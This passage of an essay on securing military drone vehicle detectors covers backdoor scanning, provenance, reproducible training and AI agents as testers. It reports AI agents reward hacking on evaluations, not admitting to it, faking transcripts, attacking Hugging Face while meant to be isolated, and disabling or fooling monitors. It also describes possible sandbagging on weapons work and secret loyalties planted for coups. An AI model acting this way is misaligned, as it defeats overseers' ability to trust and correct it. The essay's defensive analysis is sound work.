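The results for object detectors matter most here. One scanner correctly classified 94 percent of 594 detectors, compared with 61 percent for methods adapted from image classification. It took a few hundred seconds per model, while several older scanners would have needed about 50 hours, so a release pipeline could scan every new detector.

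False alarms would be a nuisance, though. Suppose the scanner catches 94 percent of backdoored models and clears 94 percent of clean ones, and one update in 200 has a backdoor. In 200 updates, the scanner would raise about 12 false alarms and one real one. If the first ten alarms are false, the staff may stop investigating new ones carefully.

Some of those alarms may still be useful. TrojAI's researchers found that clean models develop "natural" trojans when they learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. The retrained detector that treats loose fabric as a sign of a decoy has learned a similar shortcut, which a tarpaulin triggers. A backdoor scan might reveal the shortcut even though nobody planted it.

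Other results are less encouraging. The perfect score on language models came from backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the testers tried the four best programs on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, some did much worse, and the worst result was close to guessing. Less reliable backdoors can still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger many times. Researchers in the programme also found a way to reshape a backdoor so that one common kind of trigger inversion missed it.

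The scanners were also very sensitive to training settings such as the number of passes through the data. Developers may change those settings when they retrain, so a scanner that worked on the last version may need testing again before anyone relies on it for the next. If a scanner finds a backdoor, nobody can yet be sure of removing it completely, and the army may have to go back to an older version.

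### Safeguards that don't rely on behaviour

Reese and colleagues advise organizations to combine several defences, including checking a model's provenance, the record of where it came from. For the vehicle detector, this would mean recording who filmed and labelled each training image and which earlier model the developers started from. Many developers build on models that someone else trained, and no single organization can fully vet all that outside material.

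The pipeline can then sign the finished file, which protects it on the way to the drone but not from anything that happened before signing.

Reproducible training covers part of that gap. Two teams train the model separately with the same data, code and random numbers, then compare the weights. If one team has secretly changed its copy, the weights won't match. Runs without tampering don't always match exactly, because processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The teams can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, or accept small differences, which gives an attacker a little room to hide changes.

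If the shared data are poisoned, both teams will reproduce the same backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a company could also plant a backdoor just by choosing the "random" numbers, even if it ran exactly the agreed program on the agreed data. One of their remedies is to have several parties generate the numbers together. In a simple version, three offices each put a random number in a sealed envelope, then open the envelopes together and add up the numbers. One honest office is enough to make the result unpredictable, provided nobody can change a number after seeing the others. The offices also have to agree on what happens if one refuses to open its envelope.

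Another defence disrupts the trigger without finding it. The drone adds random noise to several copies of each image, runs the detector on them, and averages the results. This works against triggers that make only small changes to the image. An attacker who knows how much noise the army uses can choose a larger trigger, and the noise needed to disrupt it may make the detector unusable.

| Safeguard | What can still get past it | Who must still be trustworthy |
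|---|---|---|
| Records of the training data | False labels that were wrong from the start | Labellers and record-keepers |
| Records of the starting model | A backdoor in an approved model | The maker of that model |
| Signed builds | Anything planted before signing | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Reproducible training | Poisoned data or chosen random numbers | At least one of the teams, and the suppliers of the data |
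| Separate training and testing | Triggers that the testers don't know | The testers, and whoever can dismiss them |
| Added noise | Triggers larger than the noise | Whoever sets the noise level |

Some of these safeguards require much less trust than others. Reproducible training can work between two teams that dislike each other, because it only requires that neither team cover for the other. A signing key held by one engineer requires complete trust in that engineer.

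### The case for AI agents as testers

AI agents (models that can write and run programs) could do much of this work. They could also help choose what to test, which ordinary automation does badly. An agent examining the 20 trucks lost in the decoy update might notice loose fabric in all of them, search the archive for other covered vehicles and add a new test before the next release.

Agents would also make some long searches practical. Finding 20 missed vehicles meant looking through about 135,000 unflagged images. An analyst who spends five seconds on each would need almost 190 hours, whereas 200 agents working at the same speed would need less than one. Agents may also catch faults that people overlook because checking for them is tedious. An agent that had read both CrowdStrike's template and the program that used it could well have noticed the missing value.

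Government testers already use AI to check other AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had an automated monitor read the full record of what models did in its evaluations and label any cheating. Staff revised the monitor several times and compared its labels with cases that people had found. The US standards agency NIST used a similar tool, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. Both agencies warn that their tools may have missed some cases. People who check only the cases an AI flags don't see the ones it missed, just as the drone crews never see the vehicles their detector missed.

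### Cheating by AI agents in 2026

An agent cheats in this sense, often called reward hacking, when it passes a task's checks without doing what the task was meant to require. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, averaging over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The rates were much higher for Grok 4.7, at 50.9 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 percent, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

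The choice of agent matters. If an office used one to test 20 detectors a week, the agent would cheat on about eight tests a year at a rate of 0.8 percent, and on about 650 at a rate of 62.8 percent.

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating, but not enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 records of their work. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Clear rules and a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more after a warning.

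Agents don't reliably admit to cheating afterwards either. The British institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

The most serious case began during an evaluation in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and published its findings in August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

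Seven percent of the transcripts METR examined were fake. This may be the worst detail for anyone planning to use AI testers, because an official who wants to know what a tester did would normally read its transcript. The investigation was also narrow. Redwood Research, which worked on it with METR, explains that nearly all the data came from a single week in July and that the agreement with OpenAI ruled out other questions. OpenAI has said elsewhere that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that a compromise of its own systems continued past 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

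METR (2026) reported in June that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Real monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but they varied in quality, and agents could disable or fool them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

An agent could also do a job badly without saying so. If its training has made it reluctant to help with weapons, an agent asked to find out why a drone misses covered trucks might do a superficial job and report that it found nothing. Its report would look much like an honest report on a good detector. The army could check for this by giving the agent the same images and planted faults twice, once described as military work and once as civilian work, and comparing how many faults it finds.

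### How far these results apply to a vehicle detector

The cheating rates concern general-purpose agents, which can use tools and choose their own steps. A vehicle detector only turns images into labels. It can have a backdoor, but it can't search the internet for the answers or rewrite its own score. The 2026 results are therefore evidence about the AI tester but have little bearing on the detector.

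The exact rates won't carry over even to an AI tester, because many of the tasks were cybersecurity challenges, where breaking into systems is part of the task. A simple regression test needs only an ordinary script. The risk comes when an agent chooses the images, decides which unclear cases count as errors, or writes the summary that an official reads.

An army can give the agent fewer chances to cheat by letting it propose tests while a separate program, which the agent can't alter, runs them and stores the results. The agent could still propose easy tests. METR's finding about hard tasks is especially worrying here because detectors are hardest to test when they face new equipment, where there may be only 60 pictures and a week to finish.

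It is debatable whether minor cheating predicts anything worse. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that it does. In Anthropic research that InternetUA mentions, models that learned to cheat in training went on to behave badly in more serious ways, which gives the view some support. An army needn't settle the question before restricting what its testing agents can access.

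A test office also needs a way to catch AI agents that cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at this. It instead plants shortcuts in its tasks that leave a detectable trace when an agent uses them. A test office could leave what looks like an answer key in the agent's workspace and log any attempt to open it, though this would miss an agent that cheats without trying to open the file.

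### Whether several AI testers would fail together

Using three AI testers from different companies is a weaker safeguard if the testers share a weakness. Suppose each misses one fault in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss one fault in 1,000. But if half of each tester's misses come from a shared weakness, perhaps because all three learned from the same public images, they will all miss about one in 20, which is 50 times as many. A fourth tester with the same weakness would hardly help.

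Agents that can read each other's work may also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent then cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

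AI testers should therefore work in separate workspaces with no shared record. Someone has to check that they stay separate, because the agents in the Hugging Face case were also supposed to be isolated. Using testers that differ from each other also seems to help. In TrojAI, combining backdoor scanners from several teams worked better than combining scanners from one team.

A test office can measure how independent its testers are. It could build 100 detectors with known faults, such as one that can no longer detect covered trucks and one that can no longer detect ambulances, and have every tester examine all of them. If two testers each miss the faults in ten detectors, and their misses are independent, they should have about one miss in common. If they have six in common, the second tester catches only four of the first tester's ten misses, instead of about nine. Human testers share blind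 spots too, so the office should give its human team the same 100 detectors.

### Secret loyalties

The attackers discussed so far have been an enemy, a bribed labeller and a dishonest company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers leaders and insiders who use AI to seize power in their own country. In the past, anyone who tried this needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers could refuse. If AI systems do the soldiers' work, a plotter needs fewer people.

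One danger they describe is a secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve the state but is built to serve a particular person or small group. Whoever controls both the training and the testing of military systems could install one, because nobody else would be in a position to find it. If the system then helped build later systems, it could pass the loyalty on.

A vehicle detector is too simple to be loyal to anyone, but a backdoor in one could have a similar effect. If the army's detectors overlooked vehicles with a certain marking, its drones would be much less useful against a unit that knew the marking. An operator watching the video might still notice the vehicles, so the danger is greater with drones that select targets by themselves. A model that ranks targets or drafts orders could be more dangerous still, because a staff officer can't check its advice by looking at a picture.

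No military system is publicly known to have had a secret loyalty. The technical part of the argument is fairly strong, since backdoors work and testers can miss them. It is less certain that a plot could stay secret, because many engineers, labellers and officers may handle a model before it reaches a drone, and one of them might talk. That protection weakens as AI agents take over their jobs. The Pentagon's rule on human approval of AI-generated changes would keep at least one person involved, if it covers new weights.

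Davidson and his co-authors favour spreading control over such systems among several parties. An army could do this by building drones that load new weights only if the developer, the test office and a body outside the executive have all signed them. A plotter would have to win over or deceive all three. Any one of them should be able to withdraw a version, so that a single honest party could stop a bad update.

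Three signatures add little assurance if all three signers rely on the developer's own report. Each signer needs its own test data, access to the model, and staff who can use both. The signers also need different bosses, because an office is in a weak position to refuse to sign if most of its staff can be cut by memo, as happened at the Pentagon's test office.

In wartime, any of the three signers could hold up an urgent repair through caution, incompetence or politics, while crews kept wasting munitions on inflatable launchers. An army would want some way to override a refusal, but a plotter would use the same override. One compromise is to let the override expire after a few days and notify the other signers automatically, though this wouldn't stop a coup that took one night.

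### Whom a ruler without testers would have to trust

A ruler who dismisses human testers to avoid depending on them still needs people to build the automated tests, train the detectors and hold the signing keys. Any of these people could plant a backdoor that favours a rival, and the ruler couldn't rule that out by watching the drones perform well. A second AI could inspect the first, but the ruler would then depend on the people who build and run the second one.

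The ruler now depends on a few engineers instead of many testers, and each engineer may matter more than a tester did. One disloyal tester among a hundred can do limited harm, but if five engineers run the whole pipeline, one of them may be able to disable every drone in the army. Freezing the pipeline wouldn't solve this for long, because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and somebody has to keep retraining the detector.

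But a ruler can depend on engineers without being restrained by them. A tester can refuse openly and lawfully, for example by reporting that a detector confuses buses with launchers, while an engineer who secretly sabotages an army's drones commits a serious crime and may face execution. Most engineers who disapprove of the ruler will probably never attempt sabotage, and those who would may care more about taking power than protecting civilians.

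A ruler can also watch, reward and threaten five people more easily than a hundred. He could have two rival teams reproduce each other's training runs and scan each other's models, which would make it harder for either to plant a backdoor unnoticed. Both teams would report to him and neither would be free to publish what it found, so the same methods that protect a democracy from a dishonest developer would protect the ruler.
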